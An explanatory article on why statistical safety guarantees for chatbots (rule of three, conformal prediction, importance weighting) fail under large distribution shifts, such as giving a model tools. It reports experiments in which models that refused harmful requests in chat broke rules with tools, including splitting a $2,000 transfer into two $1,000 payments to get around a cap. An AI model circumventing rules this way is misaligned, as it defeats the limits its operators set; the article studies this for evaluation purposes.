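# When a distribution shift is too large for statistical safety guarantees

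## What a statistical safety guarantee promises and assumes

A statistical safety guarantee is a numerical limit on how often a system will fail, computed from a sample of cases whose outcomes people have checked. Medicine has used such limits for decades, and researchers now compute them for language models. They are appealing partly because they require only a count of failures in a fair sample, not an understanding of how the system works inside. But the operator relies on the limit for a different set of cases from the one sampled. Statisticians can often correct for a moderate difference between the two sets. If the difference is large enough, the sample no longer contains the information these corrections need, and the limit no longer applies to the system in use.

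Calibration data are the labelled examples used to compute the guarantee before deployment. Deployment data are the inputs the system receives in real use, usually without labels because nobody reviews most of them. The textbook assumption is that all examples in both sets are drawn independently from the same probability distribution.

Many methods assume only that the examples are exchangeable, which is weaker than assuming they are drawn independently from one distribution. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, call a sequence exchangeable if every reordering of it has the same joint distribution, so the order of the examples carries no information. Exchangeable examples all follow one distribution, but they may depend on each other. For example, if staff draw conversations at random from a finite archive without putting any back,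 the sequence is exchangeable even though each draw changes what is left for the next. A log in date order is not exchangeable if users' habits drift over the months.

### Zero harms in 3,000 conversations

Suppose an operator is about to launch a chatbot that can only produce text. Staff read 3,000 conversations drawn at random from a trial, check each one for serious harm by the chatbot, such as dangerous medical advice, and find none. The operator then claims, with 95% confidence, that the chatbot does serious harm in at most about 0.1% of conversations.

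The claim rests on a short calculation. Let p be the true share of harmful conversations. A random conversation is harmless with probability 1 − p, so n independent conversations are all harmless with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. With n = 3,000 and a harm rate of 0.01%, a clean result is likely, at 74%. With a harm rate of 0.5% it would be a freak event, at about three in ten million. The operator looks for the rate in between at which a clean result has a probability of exactly 5%:

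(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −2.996.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, which leaves p ≈ 3/n. This is the rule of three, and for n = 3,000 it gives 0.1%. (Without the approximation the answer is 0.0998%.)

The rule came into AI safety from medicine. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons reporting operations without complications. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies it to tests of language models. Kaur calculates that a test needs at least 2,995 prompts for a model with a harm rate of 0.1% to have less than a 5% chance of giving no harmful answers. On AdvBench, a widely cited set of 520 harmful prompts, the same model would have a 59% chance of giving none.

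The operator's limit is one-sided, so it allows a 5% chance of error at the upper end. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) uses a two-sided version of the exact interval, which allows only 2.5% there, and 3,000 clean results then give a limit of 0.12%. The paper also bounds how often a model gives a harmful answer to one fixed prompt, where only the model's choice of words is random. The operator's unit is a whole conversation, so the user's request varies too. Someone who sent a single prompt 3,000 times without getting a harmful answer could also report 0.1%, but that limit would apply only to that prompt.

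The derivation also assumes that the labels are correct. A count of zero harms depends on how thoroughly someone looked, as *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* notes about medical trials, and a reader who misses subtle harms will report zero for almost any chatbot. The derivation also assumes that the conversations are independent. If the 3,000 conversations come in groups of ten variations on a theme, with a modest correlation of 0.1 within each group, the standard correction that Kaur describes divides the sample size by 1.9. That leaves the equivalent of about 1,600 conversations and a limit of about 0.19%.

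An operator can check those assumptions with the test data, or at least improve on them. The last assumption is different. The arithmetic bounds p, the harm rate in the population from which staff drew the test conversations, but the claim is about next month's users. The operator therefore has to assume that next month's conversations will come from the same population, and nothing in the derivation supports this.

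Kaur uses a worst case to show how much a guarantee depends on test and deployment inputs having the same distribution. In this case, all the harm comes from a region of inputs that has almost no probability in the test and almost all the probability in deployment. The test shows no harm, but the deployed system does harm nearly every time, even though every step of the calculation was correct. A gap between test and deployment inputs is not unusual. Kaur compared AdvBench and a second public set of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries, and found the test prompts about three times as similar to one another as to the queries. The queries represent ordinary use, as Kaur points out, so the comparison does not show how close the test prompts are to real attacks.

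### Split conformal prediction

The rule of three gives an upper bound on an overall failure rate, while conformal prediction attaches a guarantee to a system's individual predictions. It returns a prediction set, which is a list of plausible answers, instead of a single answer. The guarantee concerns coverage, the probability that this set contains the true answer. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2022) describes split conformal prediction as the most widely used version. In this version, the calibration data are examples that were not used to train the model.

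Suppose the operator runs a monitor beside the chatbot, a classifier that reads each conversation and assigns probabilities to the labels "harmless", "borderline" and "harmful". Nobody knows whether these probabilities are accurate. The operator has nine labeled conversations and wants sets of labels that contain the true label at least 80% of the time, so the tolerated error rate α is 0.2.

Each labelled conversation first gets a score equal to one minus the probability that the monitor gave to the true label. The score is high when the monitor was badly wrong. The nine scores, sorted from lowest to highest, might be 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.15, 0.22, 0.30, 0.35, 0.60 and 0.85.

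The threshold is a quantile of these scores. Its position in the sorted list is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up if necessary. Here that is 10 × 0.8 = 8, so the threshold is the eighth score, 0.60.

For a new conversation, the operator calculates the score for each possible label and keeps every label that scores 0.60 or less. If the monitor gives 0.50 to "harmless", 0.42 to "borderline" and 0.08 to "harmful", the scores are 0.50, 0.58 and 0.92, so the prediction set contains "harmless" and "borderline". On an easier conversation, where the monitor gives 0.90 to "harmless", the set would contain only that label.

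The coverage guarantee follows from exchangeability. If the order of the new conversation's true score and the nine old scores carries no information, the new score is equally likely to hold any rank from first to tenth. The set contains the true label exactly when that rank is from first to eighth, which has a probability of 8/10. In general, coverage is at least 1 − α, and if there are no ties, it is at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1).

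The guarantee does not require the monitor to be accurate. A poor monitor still achieves 80% coverage, but with sets too large to be of much use. The same happens when the operator asks for high coverage with too few examples. For 95% coverage, the threshold would be the tenth-smallest score, but there are only nine, so the method returns all three labels every time. The guarantee is then vacuous, meaning that it is true but rules out no labels.

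### Confidence, and averages over inputs

"With 95% confidence" describes the test procedure. If a chatbot's harm rate is above 0.1%, the chance of seeing 3,000 clean conversations is at most about 5%. This does not mean that this particular chatbot has a 95% chance of being below 0.1%. Calculating that chance requires a judgment, made before the test, about how likely different harm rates are. By Kaur's formula, someone who had thought harm rates of 0.1% and 0.05% equally likely should, after the clean result, consider 0.05% about four and a half times as likely as 0.1%.

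The conformal guarantee is an average over two things, one of which is the draw of the calibration data. An operator who draws an unusual batch must still use the threshold it produces. For independent examples and a target of 90%, Angelopoulos and Bates show that 1,000 calibration examples typically give a true coverage between 88% and 92%. With nine examples and a target of 80%, the standard deviation of the true coverage is about 12 percentage points under the same theory. Angelopoulos and colleagues explain that this concentration of coverage around its target depends on independent draws, so exchangeability alone does not guarantee it.

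The other average is over inputs, and it can hide a high error rate within a group. Angelopoulos and Bates give the example of prediction sets that are always right for a group that makes up 90% of the population and always wrong for the other 10%. These sets have 90% coverage, as promised. No method can fully fix this, because a useful guarantee for every individual input is impossible in general without further assumptions. The operator's 0.1% is also an average over inputs. If one conversation in 2,000 is of a type in which the chatbot always does harm, the overall rate is 0.05% and the claim is true. The claim is false once that type is more than twice as common.

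### When deployment differs from calibration

A change of that sort is a covariate shift, in which the frequency of inputs changes but the outcome for any given input does not. Suppose that 5% of the test conversations were about medicine, and that the share rises to 20% after a health website mentions the chatbot. Suppose also that the chatbot does serious harm in 1% of medical conversations and in no others. The harm rate in the test population was then 0.05%, so a test of 3,000 conversations had a 22% chance of finding no serious harm. In deployment the rate is 0.2%, twice the claimed limit, although the chatbot answers every question as it did before.

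The density ratio measures such a shift input by input. It is the number of times likelier an input is in deployment than in calibration:

w(x) = (probability of x in deployment) / (probability of x in calibration).

The ratio w is 20/5 = 4 for medical conversations and 80/95, or about 0.84, for all others. (For continuous inputs, w is a ratio of probability densities.) An operator who knows these ratios can use them as importance weights. Each medical conversation in the calibration data then counts four times, and the weighted data represent the new population. Weighted conformal prediction uses these weights to set the threshold. The ratios are defined only if every kind of input that occurs in deployment also had a nonzero probability in calibration, a condition called overlap.

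In a conditional shift, the outcome for a given input changes. For example, the operator might replace the model behind the chatbot with a cheaper one. Users send the same messages in the same proportions, but some messages that used to get a safe answer now get a harmful one. Every density ratio equals 1, so reweighting does nothing. Unlabelled deployment data would not reveal the change either, because only the labels are different.

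Now suppose the operator gives the same model a web browser, a mailbox and a payment tool, and deploys it as an agent, a system that carries out tasks by calling tools. None of the 3,000 test conversations involved tools.

Experiments with other models give little reason to expect the old harm rate to carry over. In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) gave two open models identical prompts and rules for simulated bank transfers, with and without a tool for making them. The rules capped each transfer at $1,000 and forbade splitting a payment to get around the cap. Without the tool, the model Llama 3.1 never broke the rules in what it wrote. With the tool, it broke them or tried to in 63% of plain requests and 85% of requests that described the payment as something like an internal adjustment. For example, it refused in chat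 to move $2,000 but sent $1,000 twice when it had the tool. Both models are now old, and the experiment covered only one task. It also compared what the models wrote without the tool with what they did with it, but an operator who applied labels from chat to an agent would be making the same comparison.

A wider test, *Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026), found lower figures. It gave five open-weight models matched requests about finance, healthcare, education and law, with and without tools. Of the harmful requests that a model refused in chat, between 10% and 52%, depending on the model, led to an unsafe tool call when tools were available. Command R 7B had the lowest rate, but it seldom called a tool, and every call it made on a harmful request was unsafe. The requests with tools also named the tools, so this difference in wording may explain part of the gap. *MLLMs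 Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) reports weaker refusals with tools in models that handle images as well as text, including proprietary ones.

Whether the operator faces a conditional shift or a covariate shift depends on what counts as the input. If the input is only the user's request, the shift is conditional, because the outcome for the same request has changed. If the input is everything the model reads, it is a covariate shift, because each agent session starts with a list of tools and then includes the web pages, emails and receipts that the tools return. No test conversation had such a list, so the density ratio is zero for each of the 3,000 labelled conversations and infinite for every agent session.

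## Overlap and full separation

The agent is an extreme case, because after most shifts some of the calibration data remain useful. How much remains useful depends on what share of the deployment inputs are of kinds that staff have already labelled.

Calibration inputs have distribution P, and deployment inputs have distribution Q. Overlap holds if every set of inputs with probability zero under P also has probability zero under Q. Mathematicians call this absolute continuity of Q with respect to P. Papers on guarantees under shift often assume it. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026), for example, extends a limit on a system's average loss to a new population by assuming absolute continuity and a known density ratio. The condition applies in only one direction, so calibration data may include inputs that never occur in deployment. Such inputs waste labels but do no other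 harm.

Overlap alone allows density ratios w(x) of any size, while strict overlap caps them. *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates* (D'Amour, Ding and colleagues, 2017) defines strict overlap for studies that compare a treated group with an untreated one, but the definition also applies to calibration and deployment data. If equal numbers of calibration and deployment inputs are pooled, the probability that an input x in the pool came from deployment is e(x) = w(x)/(1 + w(x)). Strict overlap requires η ≤ e(x) ≤ 1 − η for some fixed η > 0. With η = 0.05, no input can be more than 19 times as likely in one set as in the other. Reweighting calibration data towards deployment requires only the upper limit on e(x).

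Overlap can also fail for part of the deployment data. Suppose 30% of next month's sessions use the new tools and the other 70% are chats like those in the test. If the harm rate in chats is 0.1%, the overall rate is between 0.07% and 30.07%, and the calibration data cannot narrow that range. As the share of sessions using the new tools grows to 100%, the range widens to 0–100% and the guarantee becomes vacuous. This is full separation, in which a rule can distinguish calibration inputs from deployment inputs without error.

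Full separation is common when a rule assigns people to groups. In an example from the textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), HIV patients' treatment depends on whether their count of CD4 cells, a type of white blood cell, is below 200 per microlitre, so the count determines each patient's group.

### Measuring the distance

Total variation distance (TV) is the largest difference in probability that P and Q give to the same event. If they have densities p and q, it equals

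TV = ½ ∫ |p(x) − q(x)| dx.

The total variation distance (TV) between two distributions ranges from 0 when they are identical to 1 when they are fully separated. If an input is equally likely to come from either distribution, someone who sees only that input can identify its source with probability at most (1 + TV)/2.

Two other measures use the density ratio w(x) directly. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence of Q from P is the average of ln w(x) over deployment inputs, and the chi-square divergence is the variance of w(x) over calibration inputs. When medical conversations rose from 5% to 20% of the chatbot's traffic, TV was 0.15, KL was 0.14 and chi-square was 0.47.

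A loss of overlap affects these measures differently. TV rises gradually and is always at least as large as the uncovered share of deployment. KL and chi-square become infinite as soon as any share is uncovered, even one session in a million, so they are infinite whether a tiny share of inputs is new or the two distributions are fully separated. Chi-square can be infinite even when overlap holds, for example when calibration inputs are normally distributed and deployment inputs are normal with the same mean and twice the variance.

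TV has the advantage of giving a limit on failures. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026), which concerns software that flags machine-written text, proves that the alert rate after a shift is at most the old limit plus TV, capped at 1. By the same argument, if the chatbot's outcome for any given conversation stays the same, a true harm rate of at most 0.1% before the medical shift becomes at most 15.1% after it. The actual rate in that example was 0.2%. The bound is loose because it allows for all the extra conversations being harmful. To use it, an operator also needs an upper limit on TV, which a small deployment sample cannot supply without further assumptions about the distribution.

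### Two normal distributions

Small differences in many features can add up to near-total separation. Suppose each input has d independent, normally distributed features, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the mean of every feature is half a standard deviation higher in deployment than in calibration. The centres of the two distributions are then δ = 0.5√d standard deviations apart. *The total variation distance between high-dimensional Gaussians* (Devroye, Mehrabian and Reddad, 2018) gives their TV as the probability that a standard normal variable falls between −δ/2 and δ/2.

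| Features (d) | TV | Best possible guessing | KL | Chi-square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 60% | 0.125 | 0.28 |
| 10 | 0.57 | 79% | 1.25 | 11 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 99.4% | 12.5 | 72 billion |

A normal density is positive everywhere, so overlap holds in every row. But at d = 100 the centres are five standard deviations apart, and a calibration example has only about a one in 3.5 million chance of lying as far along the line between them as the deployment centre. Among 3,000 calibration examples, the chance that any does is below one in a thousand. About 19 of the 3,000 would cross the midpoint, so a careful analyst could still see a little mixing. At d = 400, two samples of 3,000 would fall entirely on their own sides of the midpoint 99.8% of the time.

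Whether more data would help depends on the cause. In the normal example, the labelled sample is too small for the shift, and a large enough one would include inputs like those in deployment (the next section gives the size). If P gives those inputs zero probability, collecting more data from P would not help. The samples alone may not show which of these is true. *A First Course in Causal Inference* points out that an estimate of e(x) can be very close to 0 or 1 in a finite sample when the true value is not.

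Two samples from the same distribution can look fully separated. Suppose the operator randomly splits the 3,000 test conversations into two halves and describes each conversation by 4,000 numbers. Unless many of those numbers are redundant, some linear rule will separate the halves perfectly because it has more coefficients than examples. On new conversations, the rule would do no better than chance. Apparent separation is therefore weak evidence that two distributions differ until someone checks it on held-out examples.

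The table also depends on the features being independent. If every pair of features has a correlation of 0.1, TV at d = 100 is only 0.55, because each new feature partly repeats the others.

### What strict overlap demands of many features

The normal example violates strict overlap even with one feature, because w(x) = exp(x/2 − 1/8) grows without limit. D'Amour and colleagues note that two normal distributions satisfy strict overlap only if they are identical. Their main theorem concerns distributions in general, and it limits how far the averages of the two groups can differ. For a pool with equal numbers from each group, it implies

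average difference in means ≤ √(λ/d) × √(1/(η(1 − η)) − 4).

The left side is the absolute difference in means, averaged over all d features. On the right, λ is the largest variance a group has in any direction, and the bound uses the smaller of the two groups' values. With η = 0.05, the last factor is about 4.1. If the features are uncorrelated and have a standard deviation of 1, λ is 1, so the average difference can be at most 0.41 standard deviations for 100 features and 0.04 for 10,000. With many features, the two groups must therefore be nearly balanced on average, though they can still differ greatly on a few features. If the features are so highly correlated that λ grows in proportion to d, the bound no longer tightens as features are added.

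The number of features matters because the total KL is the sum of what each feature adds once the earlier ones are known, while strict overlap with η = 0.05 caps that total at 2.65, however many features there are. If the features are independent and each adds 0.125, as in the normal example, the total stays under the cap for at most 21 features.

An operator might limit the guarantee to inputs with moderate density ratios, which statisticians call trimming. With many features, this may leave very few inputs. D'Amour and colleagues show that the share of the pool with e(x) between η and 1 − η is at most the error rate of the best possible classifier divided by η. For the normal example with 100 features and η = 0.05, this upper bound is 12%, and the exact share is 2.7%.

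Recording more detail about each conversation makes covariate shift more plausible but overlap less plausible, and the theorem sharpens this conflict. In causal studies, researchers measure many features so that no hidden difference between the groups distorts the comparison. Covariate shift is the corresponding assumption for the chatbot. Suppose the operator records only the topic of each conversation. The medical conversations in the test might come mostly from adults with headaches, and those in deployment from parents asking about doses for infants. The harm rate among medical conversations would then change, and reweighting by topic would give the wrong answer. Recording the patient's age would help. Recording the whole text would help most, because the same chatbot given the same text has the same chance of producing a harmful answer. But long conversations rarely repeat word for word,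 so almost no deployment input would have a match in the calibration data.

### Choosing what to keep

The total variation (TV) distance between calibration and deployment data depends on the representation, which is whatever the operator computes from the raw input, such as a topic, a list of word counts or a vector from a language model. Devroye and colleagues give the general rule that applying any function to the data can lower TV or leave it unchanged, but never raise it. So if one feature separates the two sets perfectly, the full record does too.

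Dropping features always looks like an improvement by this measure, so the operator needs a separate reason to believe it is safe. The operator can drop a feature if the outcome depends only on the remaining features, in both calibration and deployment. D'Amour and colleagues call a summary of the features with this property a prognostic score, and overlap then has to hold only for that summary. *A framework for causal inference in the presence of extreme inverse probability weights* (2020) states a similar rule for medical comparisons, which need overlap only on the smallest set of features that makes the comparison fair.

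Researchers who study the effects of wording face this problem. If they want to know whether polite complaints get faster replies, the text of each complaint determines whether it is polite, so the full text separates polite complaints from the rest. *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations* (Gui and Veitch, 2022) proposes learning a representation that keeps the information needed for a fair comparison and discards information that only identifies the group.

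Neubrander, Tierney and Volfovsky (2026), in *The Confounder Trap*, measured what happens when such a representation keeps too much or too little. They simulated two groups of documents that differed in certain marker words and in their topics, and the topics affected the outcome. With the marker words left in, 99.98% of documents on average had an estimated probability of group membership below 0.1 or above 0.9. Deleting the marker words cut this to 1.7%, and the estimated effect was then within about 0.01 of its true value of 0.5. They also tried a method that erases every linear trace of the group. Overlap became almost perfect, but the error rose to 0.11, the same as with no adjustment, because the method had erased the topics too. They could delete the right words because they knew which words defined the groups, but someone comparing a chatbot's test traffic with its live traffic seldom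 knows this.

### A date, a phrase and a tool

Suppose logging software stamps each conversation with the date, and all the test conversations took place in March and all the live ones in April. The date separates the two sets completely, so TV is 1 and both KL and chi-square are infinite. But if the chatbot never sees the stamp, and the date has no other bearing on harm, the operator can drop it, which reduces the distances to those between the conversations themselves. The second condition fails if, for example, regulators recall a medicine on 1 April, because recommending it is harmless in March and harmful afterwards. An operator who drops the date in that case has a conditional shift that can't be detected from the inputs.

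Conversely, a small shift can use up the operator's entire harm limit. Suppose that a rare phrase makes the chatbot give a harmful answer every time, and that it appears in one of every 100,000 test conversations but one of every 1,000 live ones, with everything else unchanged. Overlap holds, the largest density ratio is 100, and TV is about 0.001, so the best possible guess about whether a conversation came from testing or live use is right 50.05% of the time. Yet the phrase alone produces a harm rate of 0.1%, which equals the operator's limit. A test of 3,000 conversations would have had a 97% chance of missing the phrase entirely. The small TV keeps the average harm small while the phrase remains rare. If users spread the phrase until it appears in 30% of conversations, TV and the harm rate both rise to about 30%.

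If the operator's representation omits the phrase and keeps only, say, the topic, the change looks like a conditional shift, which reweighting cannot correct. Monitoring may not catch it in time either. *Available Guardrails* (2026) reports a test of a system that answers a request only when it is confident enough. In that test, monitoring caught a conditional shift of 2.5% within 2,000 checks only 11.3% of the time.

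The agent's list of tools produces the same distances as the date stamp. Without the list, the users' requests might overlap well with those in the test. But the operator cannot leave the list out of the comparison, as it could with the stamp, because the model reads the list and acts on it, as in the bank-transfer experiment. The measured distributions would overlap, but the model's actual inputs would still differ. For some tools, such as a clock, an operator might reasonably argue that the harm rate stays the same, but it cannot test that argument with the 3,000 labelled conversations.

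## Importance weighting and the sample size it needs

When the calibration data cover deployment, an operator can reweight the old labels so that their average estimates the new harm rate. Let h(x) be the probability that the chatbot does harm in conversation x. The deployment harm rate is the average of h over Q, and multiplying and dividing by p(x) turns it into an average over P:

Σ q(x) h(x) = Σ p(x) × (q(x)/p(x)) × h(x) = Σ p(x) w(x) h(x).

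For continuous inputs, integrals replace the sums. To estimate the right-hand side, the operator multiplies each calibration label (1 for harm, 0 for none) by its conversation's weight and averages the results. Statisticians call this importance sampling.

Dividing by p(x) requires overlap, and the same h can appear on both sides only if there is no conditional shift. The operator also has to know w(x). In the medical example all three conditions hold, and the weighted average is 0.05 × 4 × 1% = 0.2%, which is the correct deployment rate.

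If a test finds no harm, the weighted estimate is zero whatever the weights are, so the operator also needs an upper limit. If no weight exceeds 4, the identity implies that the deployment rate is at most four times the calibration rate, so a limit of 0.1% on the calibration rate becomes a limit of 0.4% on the deployment rate. The limit based on total variation was 15.1%. For the rare phrase, whose density ratio was 100, total variation gives the tighter limit, about 0.2%, compared with 10% from the largest weight.

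### The variance of a weighted average

The weighted estimate is right on average over many calibration samples, but any one sample can be far off. If R is the deployment harm rate, the variance of the estimate is

(1/n) × (average of w(x)² h(x) over calibration − R²).

Since h(x) is at most 1, the variance is at most the mean squared weight divided by n. The mean squared weight is 1 plus the chi-square divergence, or 1.47 in the medical example. Dividing 3,000 by 1.47 gives an effective sample size of about 2,000.

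The harm estimate is less precise than that figure suggests, because all the harm occurs in medical conversations, which have a weight of 4. By the formula, 3,000 test conversations estimate the new harm rate about as precisely as 750 deployment conversations would, since either sample would contain about 150 medical conversations.

### How many examples are enough

Getting a small variance takes many more examples than the mean squared weight, which is about 72 billion for the two normal distributions with 100 features. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) proved in *The Sample Size Required in Importance Sampling* that a much smaller sample is often enough. Their threshold is roughly exp(KL), or about 270,000 for the same pair.

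The theorem has two halves. If n = exp(KL + t), the average absolute error in estimating a harm rate is at most

e^(−t/4) + 2 × √Pr(ln w > KL + t/2),

where the probability is over deployment inputs. For the other half, suppose that n = exp(KL − t) and that the quantity to estimate is the constant 1, so the estimate is just the average weight. The chance that it reaches even one half is then at most

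e^(−t/2) + 2 × Pr(ln w ≤ KL − t/2).

KL is the average of ln w over deployment inputs. If ln w stays close to that average, both probabilities shrink quickly as t grows, and the estimate goes from useless to accurate as n passes exp(KL).

Sanz-Alonso (2016), in *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size*, gives a simple reason for the exponential. When n examples are reweighted, the KL divergence between the weighted and unweighted samples is at most ln n, which it reaches when one example has all the weight. For 3,000 examples the maximum is 8.0, and the normal pair reaches it at 64 features. Total variation is of little use here because it can't exceed 1, however large the required sample becomes.

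At 100 features the cut-off is gradual. Among deployment inputs, ln w has a mean of 12.5 and a standard deviation of 5, so the transition extends over a factor of about 150 on either side of 270,000. Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026) found in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* that, as the problem grows, the estimate converges if and only if the weight of a random deployment input, divided by n, tends to zero. In practice, n has to exceed the weights of nearly all deployment inputs. For the normal pair with 100 features, the shares are as follows.

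| Calibration examples (n) | Deployment inputs with a weight above n |
|---|---|
| 3,000 | 82% |
| 270,000 | 50% |
| 40 million | 16% |
| 72 billion | 0.6% |

The threshold of 270,000 is therefore where accuracy begins to be possible, and an operator who wants a small error needs far more.

The last row is the mean squared weight, which takes the place of exp(KL) in a parallel theory based on chi-square. Sanz-Alonso and Wang (2020), in *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling*, show that for any outcome between −1 and 1, the self-normalised estimate described below has a mean squared error of at most four times the mean squared weight divided by n. They also prove that samples much smaller than the mean squared weight fail if the weights of deployment inputs stay fairly close to their average. The normal pair badly violates this condition, since the average weight of a deployment input is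 72 billion and the median is 270,000.

This difference between average and median explains the gap between the two thresholds. The mean squared weight over calibration inputs equals the average weight over deployment inputs, and a few enormous weights dominate that average. KL averages the logarithms of the weights, which reduces the influence of the largest ones. In the normal pair, half of the mean squared weight comes from inputs at least five standard deviations beyond the deployment centre. Only one deployment input in 3.5 million lies that far out, so an operator who can tolerate an error of 1% can ignore these inputs, but they still inflate the variance.

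The gap between the two criteria can be infinite. For the earlier pair of normal distributions with equal means, the chi-square is infinite but exp(KL) is only 1.2. The gap is unimportant in the rare-event problem that Li, Reimann and colleagues (2026) study in *Beyond exponential tilting*, because there the two criteria require samples that grow at the same rate.

Rare harms need even larger samples. An error of one percentage point is too large if the operator's limit is 0.1%. To make the estimate accurate relative to a small rate, Chatterjee and Diaconis replace the deployment distribution in the KL divergence with the distribution of harmful deployment cases. If the chatbot does harm in 0.1% of each kind of conversation, this multiplies the threshold by 1,000, and the normal pair then needs about 270 million examples.

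The data in a sample may not show that the sample is too small. Chatterjee and Diaconis took the number of heads in 100 tosses of a fair coin as the calibration input, and the number from a coin that lands heads 70% of the time as the deployment input. They used importance weighting to estimate the constant 1 and computed the standard deviation of the estimate from the same data. The standard deviation stayed fairly small at every sample size up to a million, including sizes at which the estimate was badly wrong. In a small sample nearly every weight is close to zero, so the weights vary little and the estimate looks precise.

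### Estimating the ratios

The calculations so far assume that the operator knows the density ratios. In practice the operator usually estimates them with a domain classifier, a model trained to say whether an input came from calibration or deployment. This requires inputs from both but no harm labels. If c(x) is the classifier's probability that x came from deployment, Bayes' rule gives

w(x) = c(x)/(1 − c(x)) × (number of calibration inputs)/(number of deployment inputs).

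Suppose the operator has 3,000 calibration conversations, 150 of them medical, and 600 deployment conversations, 120 of them medical. For a medical conversation, a good classifier gives odds of 120 to 150, or 0.8, that it came from deployment. Multiplying by 3,000/600 gives the correct weight of 4.

Importance weighting can work well with modest data when the distributions are close. *E-valuator* (2025), which monitors AI agents, learns its ratios by logistic regression from a few hundred calibration points and kept false alarms at the intended rate in its experiments. That result doesn't depend on accurate ratios, however, because a separate step sets the alarm threshold and works for any score.

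When the two distributions are far apart, a classifier can be almost perfect and still give very inaccurate ratios. At the deployment centre of the normal pair with 100 features, the true ratio is 270,000, so c(x) should be 0.9999963 with equal numbers of inputs from each distribution. A classifier that outputs 0.999 there would identify the source just as well, and its training loss at that point would be only 0.001 higher, but its ratio would be 270 times too small.

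Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann (2020) named this the density-chasm problem in *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation*. In their experiments it appeared whenever KL exceeded about 20. They also showed it in a problem with one unknown parameter, where neither a poor model nor poor optimisation could explain the error. The two distributions were normal, with standard deviations of 1 and one millionth. With 10,000 samples the estimate was still far off, and exponentially larger samples reduced the error only linearly. KL for that pair is about 13, so a KL below 20 does not rule out the problem.

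If the classifier can separate the two samples completely, the data no longer determine the ratio, because the classifier can keep lowering its training loss by pushing c(x) closer to 0 on one sample and 1 on the other. Kitazawa (2024), in *Bounds on Lp Errors in Density Ratio Estimation via f-Divergence Loss Functions*, describes the same problem for a wide family of training losses and notes that practitioners deal with it by stopping training early. The estimated ratios then depend partly on when they stop. Kitazawa also proves a lower bound on the root-mean-square error for smooth ratios and estimators. This bound grows exponentially with KL for every loss in the family.

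Rhodes and colleagues proposed building a chain of intermediate datasets between the two distributions, estimating the ratio for each neighbouring pair and multiplying the results. This greatly improved their estimates, but it introduces another distribution shift, because each classifier is trained on one neighbouring pair and the product has to be accurate on samples from the two original distributions. Srivastava, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating the Density Ratio between Distributions with High Discrepancy*, tested the method on two narrow normal distributions centred at −1 and 1. Each of the four classifiers was accurate on its training data but not on samples from the original two distributions. They got better results with a single classifier that also had to recognise samples from a broad third distribution overlapping both.

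Later methods follow similar lines, and *One-Step Score-Based Density Ratio Estimation* (2026) still calls the density chasm a central challenge. In *Dequantified Diffusion-Schrödinger Bridge for Density Ratio Estimation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) add a little random noise to both distributions so that they overlap, then estimate the ratio of the noisy versions. *Distributional Evaluation of Generative Models via Relative Density Ratio* (2025) compares one distribution with an equal mixture of the two, so its ratio never exceeds 2. This bound stabilises the estimate, but converting the ratio back into an importance weight w means dividing by a number close to zero wherever w is large. *Flow-Based Density Ratio Estimation for Intractable Distributions with Applications in Genomics* (2026) acknowledges that its method may perform poorly when the distributions don't overlap, and suggests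 plotting the estimated log ratios to check whether they explode.

Better ratio estimates would help an operator whose data overlap only slightly, but not where there is no overlap, because the ratio doesn't exist there, as Chen, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) stress in *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support*. These methods also don't add any harm labels.

### Self-normalising and clipping

Large weights can produce absurd estimates. In the normal pair with 100 features, a calibration example at the deployment centre has a weight of 270,000. If it is one of 3,000 examples and its label is "harmful", that example alone adds 90 to an estimate that should lie between 0 and 1.

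One remedy, called self-normalising, is to divide the weighted sum of the labels by the sum of the weights instead of by n. This keeps the estimate between 0 and 1 and requires knowing the ratios only up to a constant factor. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that the self-normalised estimate needs essentially the same sample size as the plain one.

Clipping replaces every weight above a cap B with B. The variance is then at most B/n, but the estimate loses the part of deployment that the removed weight represented. Wang and Goel (2026), in *Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts*, show that the lost share is

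1 − (average clipped weight over calibration),

and that for B = 1 this equals the total variation distance. Since harm in the lost share can be anywhere from 0 to 100%, adding the share to the clipped average gives an upper limit on the harm rate, before allowing for sampling error. With B = 1 the limit is never worse than the old harm rate plus total variation.

In the medical example, a cap of 2 loses 10% of the deployment distribution. The clipped average is 0.1%, half the true rate, and adding the lost 10% gives an upper limit of 10.1%. In the normal pair with 100 features, even a cap of 100 loses 91%. Wang and Goel build the cap into the training of the ratio estimator instead of applying it afterwards, and the sample size they need depends on the cap but not on how extreme the true weights are. They assume overlap, but the expression for the lost share also counts any deployment inputs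 that the calibration data do not cover at all.

The earlier example in which 30% of sessions use new tools shows what happens when overlap fails. The harm rate in chats is 0.1%, and every chat has a weight of 0.7. The table also gives the results when all sessions use the tools. It leaves out sampling error.

| | 30% of sessions use the tools | All sessions use the tools |
|---|---|---|
| Plain weighted average | 0.07% | 0% |
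| Self-normalised average | 0.1% | 0/0, undefined |
| Clipped average plus lost share | 30.07% | 100% |
| Possible harm rates | 0.07% to 30.07% | 0% to 100% |

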